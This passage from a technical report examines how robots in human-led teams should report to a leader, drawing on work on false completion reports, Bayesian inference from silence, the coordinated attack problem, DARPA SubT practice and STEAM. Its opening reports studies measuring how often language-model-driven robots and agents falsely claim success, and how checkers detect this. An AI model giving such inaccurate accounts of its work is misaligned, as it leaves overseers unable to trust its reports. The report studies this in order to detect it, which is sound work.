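Chen and colleagues then told the models when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path, conditions that a physical robot's controller can often detect. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of tasks completed and correctly reported rose by 13 percentage points, and false reports fell by 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its share of tasks completed and correctly reported rose by only about one point.

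These results give designers good reason to expect false claims of completion from a robot whose reports come from a language model. The percentages would probably differ for physical robots, which may have touch and force sensors that the simulated ones lacked but must also judge outcomes that no database records. A software agent's log can show whether it opened a file, but a robot's log of motor commands does not show whether a peg went into its hole. The results have little bearing on a simple robot whose status comes from fixed code, because that code can misjudge an outcome but does not compose an account of the work.

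### Attaching evidence to a report

One remedy is to send evidence with the report. A photograph might show the Lieutenant that the robot had gone behind the wrong shed. A requester who has to agree that a task is done, as in Smith and Cohen's theory, could then decide without walking over to look. But photographs take up radio bandwidth and the Lieutenant's attention, especially if five robots send one after every task.

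A photograph can also mislead. In one *FailBench* recording, grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other views show them still on the table. Navasardyan and colleagues found that cropping recordings to the part that shows whether the task succeeded raised Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and it required an extra step to choose the crop. A majority vote among three models reached 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single model, at about three times the cost.

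A force reading might show whether a peg is in place better than a picture would, and it takes much less bandwidth. Four of the *FailBench* collections include force or sound recordings, but the tests used only images, so they do not show how much such readings would help. A person may also need to know what reading to expect before they can interpret one.

An independent check avoids relying on the robot's own account. In the telecoms tasks that Advani studied, the simulated customer could check the state of the system, and false successes made up 3% of failures, far less than in airline and retail tasks. But telecoms was the only set of tasks with such a check, so something else about it may explain the difference. On the pier, an independent check could mean sending another robot to the shed, which would take that robot away from the search.

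Software can also compare a report with the robot's records. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses a language model to find each claim in a report and look for evidence of it in the log. On 419 reports it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was only asked to find unfaithful claims. Advani had much less success with language models as judges. None scored above 0.65 on AUROC in the customer-service tasks, and confident closing messages tended to sway their judgments. Yang and colleagues used a newer model and gave it specific kinds of discrepancy to look for, which may explain some of the difference.

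Advani also trained a small classifier that takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a language model. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it caught 72% of false successes, but half of its flags were wrong, so somebody still had to review the flagged runs.

Comparing a report with the log will not reveal a bad sensor reading, because both contain the same error. If the wheels have slipped, both will show five metres even though the robot moved less. Catching that error takes evidence from another source, such as GPS or a camera on the pier. This extra check may be justified before the Lieutenant declares part of the pier clear, but it is hardly needed for every short move.

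## What a leader can infer from silence

Suppose the Lieutenant sends a robot to the far end of the pier and ten minutes later has heard nothing. If the robot had no duty to report, he would learn little from its silence, because it would be just as silent if it had arrived or got stuck. The Florida researchers argued in 2008 that compulsory reports make silence informative. Since the robot must notify him if it arrives, gets stuck or fails in some other way, he can assume that a silent robot is still moving towards its goal.

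The researchers also wrote that a missing report can indicate a need to re-coordinate. This is consistent with their seemingly opposite advice if the leader considers how much time has passed. Two minutes into a ten-minute trip, he should expect silence from a robot that is working properly. After forty minutes, a lost message or an unnoticed fault is a better explanation than a very slow drive.

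The inference that the robot is still on its way depends on several things that the Lieutenant can't see. The robot has to recognise that it has arrived or failed, and it needs enough power and working software to send a message. The message has to get through, and he has to notice it. Even then, he can conclude only that the trip is not over, because the robot may not have set off yet.

### Estimating the chance that the robot is still working

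Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how fast the inference weakens. Let a be the chance that the robot has arrived by now, and f the chance that it has failed. The leader could estimate both from the distance and from earlier trips, before considering the silence. Let d be the chance that the robot detects a failure, and q the chance that a message gets through. Silence can then come about in three ways:

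- The robot is still working and has nothing to report, with probability 1 − a − f.
- It has arrived but its report was lost, with probability a(1 − q).
- It has failed, and either did not detect the failure or could not get the message through, with probability f(1 − dq).

The chance that the robot is still working is the share of the total that belongs to the first case:

```
P(working | silence) =
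    (1 − a − f) / [(1 − a − f) + a(1 − q) + f(1 − dq)]
```

The formula assumes that a robot always recognises its own arrival and never sends a false report. The table uses invented numbers, with d = 0.8 and f = 0.1 throughout.

| What explains the silence | Early in the trip (a = 0.6, q = 0.95) | Late in the trip (a = 0.85, q = 0.95) | Late, with a link known to be sound (a = 0.85, q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
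| Still working | 85% | 43% | 71% |
| Arrived, report lost | 8% | 36% | 0% |
| Failed, no report received | 7% | 21% | 29% |

Early in the trip, the reporting rule lets a leader who has heard nothing put the chance that the robot is still working at 85%, rather than 30%. Late in the trip, the rule raises the chance from 5% to 43%, so the trip is still more likely to be over than not. The radio and the robot are as reliable as before, but few robots would still be driving at this point, so lost messages and undetected faults account for more of the silence.

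If the leader knows that the link is sound, he can rule out a lost report, and the chance that the robot is still working rises to 71%. The other 29% is the chance that the robot has failed without detecting it. A better radio can't reduce that chance, and robots are far from perfect at judging whether they have succeeded.

The formula also uses the same q for a robot that has arrived and one that has failed, which is probably too optimistic. A robot may well fail where the signal is worst, such as behind a steel barrier. Suppose that late in the trip only half of failure reports get through, while 95% of arrival reports still do. The chance that the robot is still working drops to 33%, and failure becomes the most likely explanation for the silence, at 39%.

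A real lieutenant won't know these probabilities or do the sum, but he may have a fair idea of how long the trip should take, which is the number that changes while he waits.

### Telling the causes apart

A heartbeat is a regular signal showing that a robot and its link are still working. Feltovich and colleagues suggest a version in which software probes each robot at a set rate without interrupting its work. If a robot doesn't respond, they write, either communication has failed "or worse". A steady heartbeat puts the leader nearly in the situation described in the right-hand column of the table. But a signal that arrives now doesn't show that the link was working two minutes ago, when the robot may have sent its report, so the robot has to repeat the report until it gets an acknowledgement or include it in later messages.

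Heartbeats won't reveal that a robot is wedged between two pallets if the robot hasn't detected it, because its radio still works. A query is more useful here, though somebody has to think of asking. If the Lieutenant asks for the robot's position twice, a minute apart, and gets the same answer, he has reason to suspect trouble. However, a robot that counts wheel turns may give two different answers if its wheels are spinning, which would wrongly reassure him. A query can also recover a lost report, because the robot may answer that it is already at its destination.

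With a deadline, the robot must report by a set time even if it has nothing to announce. The leader can then rule out slow progress as the reason for silence, because a robot that is merely slow will send a message saying so. The 2008 rules contain no deadlines. The most useful deadline is probably the last moment at which the leader could still act on bad news, such as by sending a second robot before dark.

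Feltovich and colleagues also recommend a back-up means of communication and an agreed "safe" mode or default behaviour for robots that lose contact. For example, a robot might stop or drive back to where it last had a signal. The leader can then predict what an unreachable robot will do and learn something from whether it reappears.

| Reason for the silence | Heartbeat | Queries about position | Report due at a set time | Agreed return to radio range |
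|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | Continues | Position changes | "Still working" | Not needed |
| Arrived, one message lost | Continues | Robot is at its destination | "Arrived" | Not needed |
| Stuck without detecting it | Continues | Position stays the same | "Still working" | Not needed |
| Link down | Stops | No answer | No report | Robot comes back |
| Robot shut down | Stops | No answer | No report | Robot stays away |

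Of these methods, only the agreed return lets a leader tell a dead link from a dead robot, and only slowly. It can also mislead the leader, because a healthy robot stuck out of range won't return either.

### The coordinated attack problem

Similarly, once the robot has sent its report, it doesn't know whether the leader received it. The leader can send an acknowledgement, but then doesn't know whether that arrived, and so on.

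Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the messenger may get lost or captured. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now B doesn't know that A has received the acknowledgement. A could acknowledge it in turn, but then A wouldn't know whether B had received that message.

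*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough for the generals to coordinate an attack. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which the generals can attack. It can't be zero, because B would never have heard of the plan. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other must attack even if that message was lost. One fewer delivered message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the number being the smallest.

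What the generals lack is common knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Common knowledge of φ, written Cφ, requires every layer of an endless series:

```
Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …
```

Each message that arrives adds at most one layer of knowledge about what the other side knows. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may always fail to arrive, a group can have common knowledge only of what would have been common knowledge without any messages. The generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow.

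Reliable delivery doesn't necessarily give two parties common knowledge that a message has arrived. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) describes a case in which Alice's messages always reach Bob, but take anything up to a known time ε. Alice must wait for ε before she knows that Bob has her message, and each further layer of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another ε. Common knowledge requires infinitely many layers, so they never reach it, even if ε is a nanosecond. If they share a clock and Alice writes the sending time in the message, they reach it once ε has passed, because both know that Bob must have the message by then. But this still needs a link that always delivers on time.

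This is a difficulty for joint intentions theory, because mutual belief has the same endless layers as common knowledge. The robot that read the collection note on the loading dock could keep messaging its partner upstairs and never strictly fulfill its duty to create mutual belief. Singh finds it puzzling that theories meant for practical use rest on a notion that researchers use mainly to prove that certain tasks are impossible.

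Belief is easier to reach than knowledge because a belief can be false. Two robots could both assume that an acknowledged message has settled the matter, and they would usually be right. Halpern and Moses discuss a similar shortcut for links that always deliver, in which each party treats a fact as common knowledge slightly too early. For a short period, the parties may then act on different beliefs about the world.

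Teams can mostly avoid the problem because they seldom need the perfect coordination that the generals need. Fagin and colleagues suggest relaxing that requirement, and a report to a leader needs very little coordination. If the Lieutenant learns that a robot is stuck, he can send help straight away, whether or not the robot knows that he knows. With an acknowledgement, the robot also knows that he knows, so it can stop repeating the report. Neither of them needs any further knowledge about what the other knows.

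Arranging the work so that a lost message does little harm also helps. Suppose one robot is guarding an exit and another is coming to relieve it. If the guard stays until its replacement reports that it is in position, a lost message leaves two robots at one exit, which is wasteful but safe. If the guard left at an agreed time instead, the exit would be unguarded if the replacement had broken down on the way.

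Two parties that must act together can settle for a high probability of doing so. Halpern and Moses say this is achievable under suitable assumptions about delivery. If each message has a 95% chance of arriving, and General A sends three copies and then attacks regardless, he attacks alone about once in 8,000 attempts. That figure assumes the losses are independent, but three copies sent by radio into the same dead spot are likely to fail together.

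### Robots out of radio range

In the Subterranean Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA had teams of robots search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for objects such as mobile phones. Only one person per team, a supervisor outside the entrance, was allowed to communicate with the robots during a run. Ackerman reported in *How Robotics Teams Are Solving the Biggest Problem at DARPA's Subterranean Challenge* that teams in the tunnel round had a lot of trouble communicating consistently with their robots.

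*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winners of the 2021 final handled lost contact. Their robots sent heartbeats, status data, maps and reports of finds whenever they had a connection, and sent video only if the supervisor selected them. The supervisor also decided whether a robot could leave radio range. If a robot had to stay in range, its software kept testing the connection, and after several failures in a row the robot retraced its path until contact returned. A robot that was allowed to leave got a time budget, which ranged from 5 to 13 minutes in the final, and turned back when it ran out. The team allowed as long for the return as for the outward trip, so a robot with a 10-minute budget could be away for 20 minutes.

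While a robot is out of range, q is zero and the formula above reduces to 1 − a − f, so silence doesn't change the supervisor's estimate. This changes once the robot is due back under the agreed default. A supervisor who has heard nothing after 15 minutes from a robot with a 10-minute budget has no cause for alarm, but after 25 minutes he has good reason to think something has gone wrong.

The CERBERUS walking robots also had a watchdog program for undetected trouble. If a robot had not moved for a set time, the program made it go back the way it had come. But in a preliminary run, a robot allowed to explore beyond radio range caught a foot in a railway track, drew too much current trying to walk on, and shut down. A robot in that state can't report its failure or carry out a default behaviour.

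For the next preliminary run, the team wanted to keep every robot available for the final, so it kept them all within radio range, which meant they explored less new ground. In the final, the team let them out of range again. It believed, without a direct comparison, that short trips with frequent contact worked better than long ones that ended only near the close of the run. This approach made the supervisor's job somewhat harder, because his map could show an out-of-contact robot only at its last received position.

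Team MARBLE, which came third, used a different rule for returning. A robot headed back towards radio range once it had three unreported finds, or had explored for five minutes with one find waiting (*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, 2023). This gets discoveries to the supervisor quickly, but makes a long absence harder to interpret. A robot that has found nothing has no reason to come back, so the supervisor can't tell an empty tunnel from a broken robot. A time budget makes absence easier to interpret, although it brings some robots back with nothing to report.

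MARBLE's message system avoids most of the generals' difficulty by repeating reports. Each robot broadcasts a new message every second and expects no acknowledgement. Reports of finds go into a growing list, so any message that gets through also contains the finds from those that did not, and the robot doesn't need to know which messages arrived. Pictures and maps are too large to send every second, so the robots wait for acknowledgements of these. If an acknowledgement is lost, the robot sends the same data again. In the final, a robot with undelivered pictures of its finds had to stay in contact until the base station had received them all.

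Other robots can also pass on news of a robot that the supervisor can't reach. MARBLE's robots include their neighbours' data in their own broadcasts. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes a similar arrangement in CSIRO Data61's system, where robots exchange data so that one can deliver another's along with its own. News that arrives this way may be several minutes old, and the supervisor needs to know its age before drawing any conclusion from it. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) reports that during the earlier rounds CSIRO Data61 stopped developing its own communication system, bought one, and concentrated on making the robots more independent.

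A fault at the leader's end can also cause silence. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) describes a run in which a brief power cut made the operator lose half of the base station's display and contact with most of the robots. The formula treats each robot separately, so it would count these silences as independent signs of trouble. An operator who sees most of the heartbeats stop at the same moment would do better to check the base station before the robots.

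## Deciding which events are worth a report

A leader can learn from a robot's silence only if the robot reliably reports what happens to it. But reports take time to read, and a leader who gets too many will start to miss some. The 2008 rules don't limit how many reports a robot can send.

Under those rules, a team leader gets two messages for every task he gives a robot (an acknowledgement and a final report), two for every action that a robot starts on its own initiative, and one for every request from a higher authority. Suppose he leads n robots, and in an hour each of them handles r of his requests, s self-initiated actions and h requests from above. The total is then:

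```
messages per hour = n × (2r + 2s + h)
```

The table assumes that each robot handles four requests an hour from the leader and one from a higher authority, none of them covered by a waiver.

| Self-initiated actions per robot per hour | 1 robot | 5 robots | 10 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 65 | 130 |
| 12 | 33 | 165 | 330 |
| 60 | 129 | 645 | 1,290 |

In the top row, most messages are about work the leader asked for, so he can get fewer messages by asking for less work. In the bottom row, more than 90% are about work nobody asked for.

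Control rooms in the process industries have a similar problem with alarms, and their benchmarks give some idea of how much one person can handle. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a widely used industry guide sets a target average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. Emerson, a maker of control systems, cites 12 an hour as the most an operator can manage in the long run. IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, defines an alarm flood as a rate too high to manage effectively, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. One robot in the top row exceeds Emerson's limit, and five such robots exceed the rate for a flood.

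These limits are probably too strict for robots' reports, because an alarm indicates a problem the operator must act on, whereas "search completed" may need only a glance. The message rate in the bottom row would still be unmanageable. Five robots there send almost 11 messages a minute, and HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency will quickly abandon the alarm list. At Esso's Longford gas plant in Australia, operators normally had 300 to 400 alarms a day, but during one incident they had 8,500 in a 12-hour shift.

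The message rate can also rise well above its average. A sudden downpour might make several robots abort their tasks at once, so the leader would get the most messages when they had the least time to read them. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how the volume of alarms in bad conditions can itself cause failures by overloading the operator. Quieter periods carry the risk of alert fatigue, in which people who keep getting messages that need no response respond more slowly to the ones that do.

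### What counts as an action

A sensible definition of "action" would remove many of these messages. In a petrochemical plant that HPOG describes, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%. Obstacle avoidance would probably be a mobile robot's main source of unnecessary messages if the software treated every swerve as a self-initiated action.

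An action that a robot takes on its own initiative is worth reporting if it changes something the leader may be relying on, such as where the robot will be, when it will be free or whether it is still doing its assigned task. Leaving a search to investigate a noise is therefore worth reporting, but steering around a crate is not, because it is part of the search.

A simple robot cannot detect what its leader is relying on, so a designer has to use something that software can measure instead. For example, the robot could send a start notice only if the action is still under way after 30 seconds, and a completion notice only if it has sent a start notice. If two of the 60 actions in the bottom row last that long, the five robots send 65 messages an hour instead of 645. The robot would still have to report failures that happen before 30 seconds, because it can get stuck within ten.

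Because of the delay, the leader cannot stop an action during its first 30 seconds unless he already knows about it. That is acceptable for a look behind a pallet but not for an action that is dangerous or hard to undo, such as driving down a ramp into the water. A robot could also make twenty detours of 25 seconds each and lose more than eight minutes without sending a notice, so the rule would also need a limit on total detour time.

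### Weighing a message against the cost of silence

Even 65 messages an hour may be too many, and some will tell the leader things he already knows or has no use for. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes STEAM, a program that lets the sender judge whether the leader needs each message. STEAM controlled teams of simulated helicopter pilots and football players.

Tambe's first pilots had no general duty to report, only coordination plans written for particular situations, and these plans failed in unforeseen ways. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it. Tambe therefore gave STEAM the duty to report from joint intentions theory. Sending a message every time the theory required one was very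 burdensome, so Tambe added a test for whether to send it.

Let B be the benefit to the team of ending the joint task properly, and C<sub>c</sub> the cost of a message. Let τ be the probability that the teammates do not already know the fact, and C<sub>mt</sub> the cost of the confusion if they don't. Sending the message is worth B − C<sub>c</sub>, and staying silent is worth B − τC<sub>mt</sub> on average. B cancels out, so an agent sends the message only if:

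```
τ × Cmt > Cc
```

The numbers below are invented for the pier, with costs in minutes of the team's time. A message costs one minute, including the interruption.

| Event | τ | C<sub>mt</sub> | τ × C<sub>mt</sub> | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot passes a landmark in the Lieutenant's view | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | No |
| Robot sees the intruder, probably in the Lieutenant's view | 0.1 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
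| Robot gets stuck behind the shed | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| Robot finishes a brief detour behind the shed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |

Tambe's pilots behaved similarly. In good visibility they did not announce that they had reached a point on their route, because the others could see this and little depended on it. They did announce enemy tanks, even though the others had probably seen them too. The 2008 waivers apply the same idea crudely, in effect setting τ to zero for certain commands.

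An agent may also be unsure that the event has happened. STEAM handles this with δ, the probability that the event really does end the joint task, and C<sub>n</sub>, the nuisance of a false alarm:

```
δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn
```

Suppose the robot behind the shed estimates a 30% chance that it is stuck, and a false alarm would waste ten minutes. The left side is 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 and the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so the robot should not report a failure. STEAM also has a weaker message, which warns of a threat to the task without ending the task. A warning carries no penalty for a false alarm, but it brings a smaller benefit. "I may be stuck" would be worth sending as long as the benefit was only slightly smaller.

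Tambe compared the STEAM team with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that seldom did. The cautious team sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM for the same mission. With more than six agents in one type of mission, or seven in another, its simulation could no longer run in real time on the available computer. The reckless team sent even fewer messages than STEAM, but in one test it got stuck on the way to the battle position because nobody sent a message of medium importance. When visibility was poor, STEAM's pilots began to announce points on the route that they had previously passed in silence.

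The saving shows how wasteful a blanket duty to report can be among agents that see much the same things. It doesn't show how much a human leader would gain, because the teams contained only programs. STEAM estimated τ by assuming that teammates have identical senses, so that anything one agent could see, others in the same place could see too. The Lieutenant has no laser scanner, and he may be looking at his display even when he is standing next to the robot.

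### How good is STEAM's test?

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe used a simpler example to calculate how much STEAM loses by using such a rough test. An escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar somewhere along a route, and a transport helicopter has to fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. The transport may see the destruction itself, or the escort can send a message, which carries a penalty.

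The experiment varied the message cost and the transport's chance of seeing the event, which gave 121 combinations. For each, it compared simple policies with one that calculates the expected benefit of a message by considering every possible course of events.

| Escort's policy | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always report | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never report | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of confusion | 0.063 | 0.587 |
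| STEAM, medium cost of confusion | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting and never reporting did equally badly on average, though in opposite conditions. The averages match partly because they count all 121 combinations equally, including many in which messages carry a heavy penalty or the transport can see perfectly well. A team whose members are usually out of sight would lose much more by never reporting.

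STEAM did better than either but tended to send too many messages when they carried a heavy penalty and the transport was unlikely to see the event. It also made the same choice wherever the radar was. The better policy considered how far the transport still had to fly, because news that lets it speed up is more useful early in the journey. Similarly, a robot's report that one side of the pier is clear is more useful while the Lieutenant still has most of the search to plan.

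Under the best policy, when the transport had a good chance of seeing the radar's destruction, the escort waited one step and watched, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It then sent the message only if the transport kept flying slowly, because speeding up indicated that the transport already knew. A robot on the pier could do the same by checking whether the Lieutenant had already started to walk towards it. However, the average gain over the next-best policy was only 0.011, and finding the policy took more than two and a half hours of computing for a problem with two helicopters and one possible message. The calculation also assumed that every message arrives and that the escort knows all the relevant probabilities.

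### Graded notifications and queries

A designer can let a person choose which events the robot reports, instead of having the robot estimate what that person needs. *An Event-based Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams* (Petersen and von Stryk, 2011) proposes such a scheme for a supervisor who sets goals for several robots but does not drive them. The scheme has three levels of notification and three kinds of query.

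| Message | When the robot sends it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A regular event occurs | A task starts or finishes |
| Warning | Something unexpected but not critical happens | A task is taking too long |
| Error | Something critical happens | A camera stops working |
| Query with veto | The robot has chosen and will act after a set time unless the supervisor objects | Crossing ground that it is not sure it can manage |
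| Query with confirmation | The robot has chosen but waits for approval | A football robot wants to stop being goalkeeper |
| Supervisor's decision | The robot lists the options without choosing | It may have found a victim |

A query with veto is a compromise between the 2008 start notice and a duty to ask permission. A robot that hears a noise could announce that it will leave the search in 20 seconds unless the Lieutenant objects. This gives him a chance to stop it before it moves, but the robot still goes ahead if he doesn't answer. In *Towards a General Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams*, Petersen and von Stryk allow the veto period to continue after the robot has begun. They point out that if the period ends before the robot starts, the supervisor can't use the veto to stop it later.

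The robots combine simple signals into more useful events. A robot sends a low-battery warning only after the voltage has stayed below a threshold for several seconds, so a brief dip doesn't trigger it. A robot also sends a warning if it is still trying to work but has gone some time without entering a room, leaving one or travelling three metres. This would catch some of the stuck robots that the 2008 rules miss because the robots' software still lists the action as under way.

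The supervisor chooses which messages to receive by setting an event type, a topic or a whole level to "send" or "do not send". Anything without a setting follows a general default. A supervisor who trusts the robots might turn off all progress messages except the warning about a lack of progress. When two settings conflict, the newer one applies, and the system can ask the supervisor to confirm it. Petersen and von Stryk suggest that inexperienced supervisors start with everything on and turn messages off as they learn which ones they don't need. That seems sensible, though it gives beginners the most messages.

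They knew the 2008 rules and argued against static rules about what to report, because the right amount of reporting depends on the mission, the supervisor's preferences and how much the supervisor trusts the robots. Their alternative has its own risks, because a "do not send" setting forbids the message, whereas a 2008 waiver only lifts the duty to send it. They describe a supervisor who is looking for victims and hides all unrelated events, even critical ones, because other people are monitoring the robots' health. If one of those people leaves, nobody may notice that a robot has failed.

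The scheme can also change the settings automatically. For example, when several queries are waiting for an answer, the robots stop sending queries that allow a veto, since these would probably expire before the supervisor saw them. The robots presumably go ahead anyway, so supervisors lose the chance to object when they are busiest. Petersen and von Stryk had begun to build the scheme into rescue and football robots but had not yet tested it in user studies.

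### Learning when to ask for help

A robot can also learn from experience which messages are worth sending. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people, mostly novices, each supervised Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, as it explored an outdoor area. The robot navigated by itself but sometimes got stuck or went over the same ground. Participants could then help it by placing a waypoint on a map. They also had to check a steady stream of images in which the robot had labelled objects, so they could not watch the map all the time.

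Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot gave no alerts. In another, it followed fixed thresholds and raised an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, a learned policy decided when to raise an alert.

Jiang and colleagues trained this policy on records of 134 simulated missions. Its inputs at each step were the robot's recent movement and progress, the obstacles nearby and the time since the last alert. Training rewarded progress, and much more so when the progress followed an alert and a person's intervention. It penalized alerts that led to unhelpful interventions, and alerts that the person ignored if the robot then managed by itself. The network also learned to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

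| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Seconds from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored 14% more than with threshold alerts and 19% more than with no alerts, and both differences were statistically significant. It also raised 37% fewer alerts than with thresholds. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated their workload significantly lower with learned alerts than in either of the other conditions. Recovery time did not differ significantly.

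The two kinds of alert also did not differ significantly in trust or in how useful participants found them. Average trust was slightly higher with thresholds, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because those alerts came at moments people could understand, such as when the robot stopped. With only 20 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

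Even the learned policy produced 10.7 alerts in ten minutes from a single robot, just above IChemE's example of an alarm flood. Yet people found the work easier than with no alerts at all. One participant wrote, "Great to have assistance while I was verifying objects." A message can reduce workload if it saves someone from repeatedly checking, so counting messages alone overstates the burden they add. This may not hold for five robots that each need this much help, and Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work.

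A simpler policy might achieve much of the improvement. In a simulation with modelled users, Jiang and colleagues tested a version that applied fixed cut-offs to the network's two predictions. It raised an alert when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help. Compared with the threshold alerts, this version increased the explored area by a little over half as much as the learned policy did. A leader could understand and predict this rule more easily than the learned policy, although it would still rely on a neural network's predictions.

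These alerts are requests for help, so the leader doesn't learn from them that a search has finished or that the commander has borrowed the robot. They are also an unreliable guide to failure, because when the robot was struggling, the policy raised more alerts if it predicted that a person's help would be useful. A robot that had fallen into a hole might therefore be less likely to raise an alert than one caught behind a chair. That is reasonable if the only aim is to get the robot moving again, but a leader with other robots needs to know about the one in the hole to reassign its work.

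### Fixed rules or selective reports?

The main argument for selection is that a report helps only if the leader reads it. If the Lieutenant overlooks a failure among 645 messages in an hour, requiring the robot to report it has not helped him. Selection can also account for circumstances that a fixed rule does not, such as whether he is standing beside the robot.

But selective reporting makes a robot's silence harder to interpret. Under a fixed rule, a silent robot has nothing to report unless its detection or radio has a fault. Under STEAM's test, it may also have failed at its task and decided that the leader already knew. A withheld report has the same effect on the leader's estimate as a lost one. The leader could allow for this if he knew the robot's values for τ and C<sub>mt</sub>, but he would also have to work out the robot's estimate of what he knows.

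The robot's estimate is also a weak point. In the flight simulator, the first officer who was struggling to keep the plane level did not mention it because he assumed that the others knew about the fuel leak. In Tambe's terms, his estimate of τ was much too low. He was an experienced pilot sitting beside his captain, and a robot behind a shed has far less information. To estimate C<sub>mt</sub>, the robot also has to know what the leader is planning. If the Lieutenant has just decided to send everyone else through the passage that a robot is blocking, the robot's silence would now do much more harm, but the robot doesn't know that.

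The two approaches also differ in how easily people can correct them. A leader who gets too many messages will notice and can ask for fewer. If a robot withholds something important, he may find out only when his plan goes wrong, or not at all. This favours a fixed duty for events that are rare and serious if missed, such as failures, aborted tasks and requests from a higher authority. Selection is safer for routine starts and completions, especially if the leader chooses what to leave out, because he then knows which events can happen without a report.

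### Digests, priorities and logs

A digest collects routine messages and delivers them together. The five robots in the top row of the first table send 65 messages an hour. Twenty of these are acknowledgements, which the leader expects because he has just given an order. Five are notices of requests from above. If one action in ten fails or is aborted, three more are reports of trouble. The other 37 concern routine starts and completions. If a single digest for the whole team delivers those every ten minutes, the leader has 14 unexpected interruptions an hour: five notices, three reports of trouble and six digests. He learns of a routine completion five minutes late on average, so he should be able to ask for immediate notice of one he is waiting for.

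The leader will also notice if a regular digest doesn't come. The digest should list any robot that has sent nothing, or he may not notice that the robot is missing from it.

Priority levels keep every message but change how it reaches the leader. An error might sound a tone, a warning might appear on the screen, and information might go straight to a list. But someone has to assign the levels in advance. Petersen and von Stryk class both an aborted task and one that is running late as warnings. That is reasonable for a robot photographing buoys, but if a robot has stopped guarding the intruder's only way out, the Lieutenant needs to know at once. A leader could raise the level for a particular task when assigning it, much as the Commander on the pier asked to be told when the teams were in position.

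A log that the leader can read on demand interrupts nobody. It helps someone who takes over a team mid-mission or wants to know why a robot is not where it should be. On its own, though, it does not solve the problem that reporting rules were meant to solve, because the leader has to suspect something before checking it. If the log is stored only on the robot, the leader also can't read it when the robot is out of range.

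Digests, priorities and logs work best when the robots send every required report and software on the leader's side selects which ones to show him. The software can then treat a missing report as a sign of trouble, even if the leader never sees most of the reports that arrive. It can also adapt its selection to the leader without changing what the robots have to do. This saves the leader's attention but not radio capacity. Short status messages use little capacity, so on an open pier with a good network the robots can usually send them all. Underground, where capacity is scarce, or in places where an enemy might detect a transmission, the robot itself has to select which reports to send.

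## Measured effects of reports on awareness and team performance

A leader who receives reports should know more about the team and make better decisions. No published experiment appears to have compared a team that follows the 2008 notification rules with one that doesn't, but researchers have tested parts of this claim by varying what a robot tells people. In the experiments closest to that comparison, people generally trusted a robot more and felt they understood it better when it told them what it was doing, and they did not find the work harder. There is weaker evidence that they knew more about the situation, and only some of the experiments found that anyone performed better.

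### How researchers measure awareness

Suppose a robot gets stuck behind the shed and reports it. The most direct way to measure whether the report improved the Lieutenant's awareness is to stop the exercise and question him about the situation. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator. Researchers first list what the person needs to know, then freeze the simulation at random moments, ask questions and compare the answers with the simulator's record. They can ask about each of Endsley's levels, for example where the robot is, why it has stopped and whether it will finish the search before dark.

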